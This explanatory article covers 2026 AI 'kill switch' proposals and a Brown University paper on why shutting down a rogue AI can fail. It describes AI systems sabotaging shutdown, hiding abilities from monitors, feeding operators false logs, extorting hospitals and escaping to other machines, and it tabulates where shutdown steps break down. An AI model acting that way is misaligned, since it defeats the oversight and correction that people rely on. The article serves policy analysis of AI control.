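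In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire, Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would create a legal process for shutting down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to companies that offer outsiders an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from responding, cut off particular users and shut the model down completely.

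The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
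- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that defied an order for as long as the June suspension lasted could be fined up to $360 million.

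An appeal would not pause the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the official who issued it had to respond. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

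Homeland Security would have no direct access to a company's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company would carry out a shutdown order itself, so the bill would not create a government control channel that an intruder could capture. Someone who broke into the department might forge an order, but the company could check it before obeying. But the government would still rely on the company's cooperation, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises as a concern.

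The bill could also be used politically. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order to suspend accounts would still require an incident and a proportionate response, but no clause specifically prevents the Secretary from singling out foreign customers. The bill would not repeal the export powers that the government used in June, so an official could use those to avoid the bill's limits.

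Rep. Ted Lieu's bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming, or adversarial testing, but defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. Lawyers could argue that the exemption didn't cover the attack because the agents had left that environment.

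Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, doubts that the government could use the power fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that misuse was far more likely, and that companies might do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. The June order supports his worry about misuse. It also weakens the case for doing nothing, because officials suspended two models without the findings, appeals and reports that the bill would require.

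Supporters think a reliable shutdown switch would help the industry. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the switch to a car's brakes. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. This is plausible for customers who control the switch, but foreign customers may be less reassured if the U.S. government can use it.

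### Leaving the switch with the company

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an alternative, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy thought another study would only delay action.

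Company control gives the government less leverage, but it relies on people who lose money when they shut a model down. They may also be slow to recognise the emergency, as OpenAI was in July. A company's decision can affect foreign users as much as a government's can, and a government may be able to influence the company's decision informally.

California has considered combining company control with outside checks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down. On 18 September 2026 he ordered officials and experts to study the idea again, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported. The order does not require a switch. Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November, including on whether an independent organisation should continually verify that a company's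 switch works, according to La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”*.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the recommendations could lead to a special session of the state legislature. They cover placing outside evaluators in AI companies and mandatory reporting of loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so much of the work may fall to his successor.

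At the end of November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the Congress ended on 3 January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats would have a new chance to regulate AI when they took control of Congress in 2027, but that President Trump resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he signed with company leaders in September relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors.

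Federal law could also weaken California's plans. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit, incident reporting and risk transparency duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, had since outlined a version that would preserve stronger state laws but had not published the text.

### Cutting the power

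A legal order can still fail if nobody can carry it out. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), there is "no actual red button" for AI. A powerful system may also run on many computers at once. The usual last resort is to cut the electricity.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published in October, concludes that American officials could not shut down a rogue AI system both quickly and legally. It places shutdown at the end of six steps, each of which can fail.

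| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control |
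| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and exchange points | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

These failures might occur together. A capable AI could deceive the people responsible for stopping it, falsify what its monitors show, or take over the systems that would deliver the shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues therefore think an adversarial AI would try to cause several failures at once.

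The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The AI may be hard to locate, because running a model takes much less computing than training it, so a rogue system could use smaller and less visible sites than those where it was trained. Backup power could also keep data centres running, as it did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper also describes several legal and institutional uncertainties that could stall an order.

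Ordering a utility to cut a data centre's power would not shut it down immediately, because data centres are built to survive blackouts. Batteries keep the computers running while diesel generators start, and the generators can then run until they are out of fuel, often for a day or more. To stop the computers sooner, someone would also have to enter the site and turn off the generators. If the building is shared, other customers would lose power too, possibly including hospitals or emergency services.

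Colgan and colleagues think a court order to the operator is a more realistic route when companies will not act voluntarily, though it takes time. They also accept that cutting the power would probably fail against an AI that could move to other machines faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

They therefore focus on a moderately capable system in a known place. In their example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands money disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

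The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help in this example. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the system, so the bill might not cover it. The developer might be large enough, but it could not carry out an order to stop an agent it does not control. The Secretary could widen the definitions by regulation, which the bill requires to be updated every year, but would have to do so before the emergency.

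Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This criticism is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep a working shutdown ability, but it does apply to models outside the developer's control, which the bill provides no practical means of stopping.

### Several keys, audits, logs and shared custody

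The main ways to restrain whoever can shut a system down each prevent a different kind of abuse or failure. No government has tried them all on AI, so the delays below are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Delay in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Several key holders | One official shutting down a system for improper reasons | Minutes to hours, or indefinite if a necessary holder refuses |
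| Outside audit | A switch that does not work, or a false report that it has | Almost none if auditors test it beforehand |
| Logged use | Secret orders and later disputes about who gave them | Seconds |
| International custody | One country cutting off others | Days or longer, unless members approve some actions in advance |

Dividing the power to shut a system down among several people is a safeguard only if they might disagree. The rule that two officers must act together to launch an American missile restrains the crew but not the president, who can order a launch alone. Adding a requirement for the Commerce Secretary's consent to the AI Kill Switch Act would leave a similar gap, because the Commerce Secretary serves the same president as the secretary who holds the shutdown power. Requiring approval from an on-call judge would be a stronger check.

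Waiting for a second approval may matter less than it seems. In AISI's July incident, agents had been active for three days before the first alert, so another hour would have made little difference. The delay would matter more if an AI could spread within minutes. One answer is to let a single official suspend a system for 72 hours and require independent approval for anything longer. Under that rule, the June order would have expired on 15 June unless somebody outside the administration had agreed to extend it. The rule suits AI models because a company can usually restart a suspended model, though even a short interruption could be dangerous if a hospital depended on the model.

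Audits are most useful before an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would require one after a company reported that it had obeyed an order, but by then a faulty switch would already have failed. The continuous checks that California is considering could find the fault earlier, but they would be difficult because auditors would need to know whether the model could interfere with its own shutdown. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

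An auditor who learns how to shut a system down also learns what an attacker would need to know. Companies could limit this danger by keeping the exact controls secret and letting auditors watch a test on a separate copy, but this would provide less assurance about the live system. To restrain the government, the audit would also have to examine the shutdown order, since even a reliable switch can be used to carry out an improper order.

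Logging adds almost no delay. A useful log would record who gave an order, on what evidence and when it ended, with copies outside the company and the department so that neither could quietly change it. A similar record might have exposed the intruders in Vodafone's Greek network sooner. But logs deter misuse only if somebody reads them and has the power to respond. The June suspension shows the limits of openness, since it lasted 18 days even though Anthropic announced the order on the day it took effect.

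International custody could do the most to prevent one country from using shutdown as leverage. In the strongest form of custody, an international body would own the data centres that train frontier models, much as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned uranium plants. As under that proposal, the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure others were complying. A government could also secretly copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, whereas seizing an enrichment plant would alert its owners.

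Governments could share only the shutdown decision. They might agree that the country hosting a model can suspend it immediately, but that an international panel must approve any suspension of foreign users that lasts longer than a few days. The host could then respond quickly at first. The arrangement would still depend on the host obeying the panel, and a member that benefited from the suspension might try to block the panel's decision.

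A reserve could reduce the leverage without giving other countries any control over the switch. The IAEA owns a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that member states can buy if political trouble interrupts their normal supply. Foreign hospitals and banks could similarly keep access to an older, less dangerous model while a newer one was suspended. The AI Kill Switch Act already directs the Secretary to consider moving services to an earlier version. If companies prepared those versions in advance and governments promised not to shut them down too, officials could stop a dangerous model at once with much less harm to the people who depended on it.
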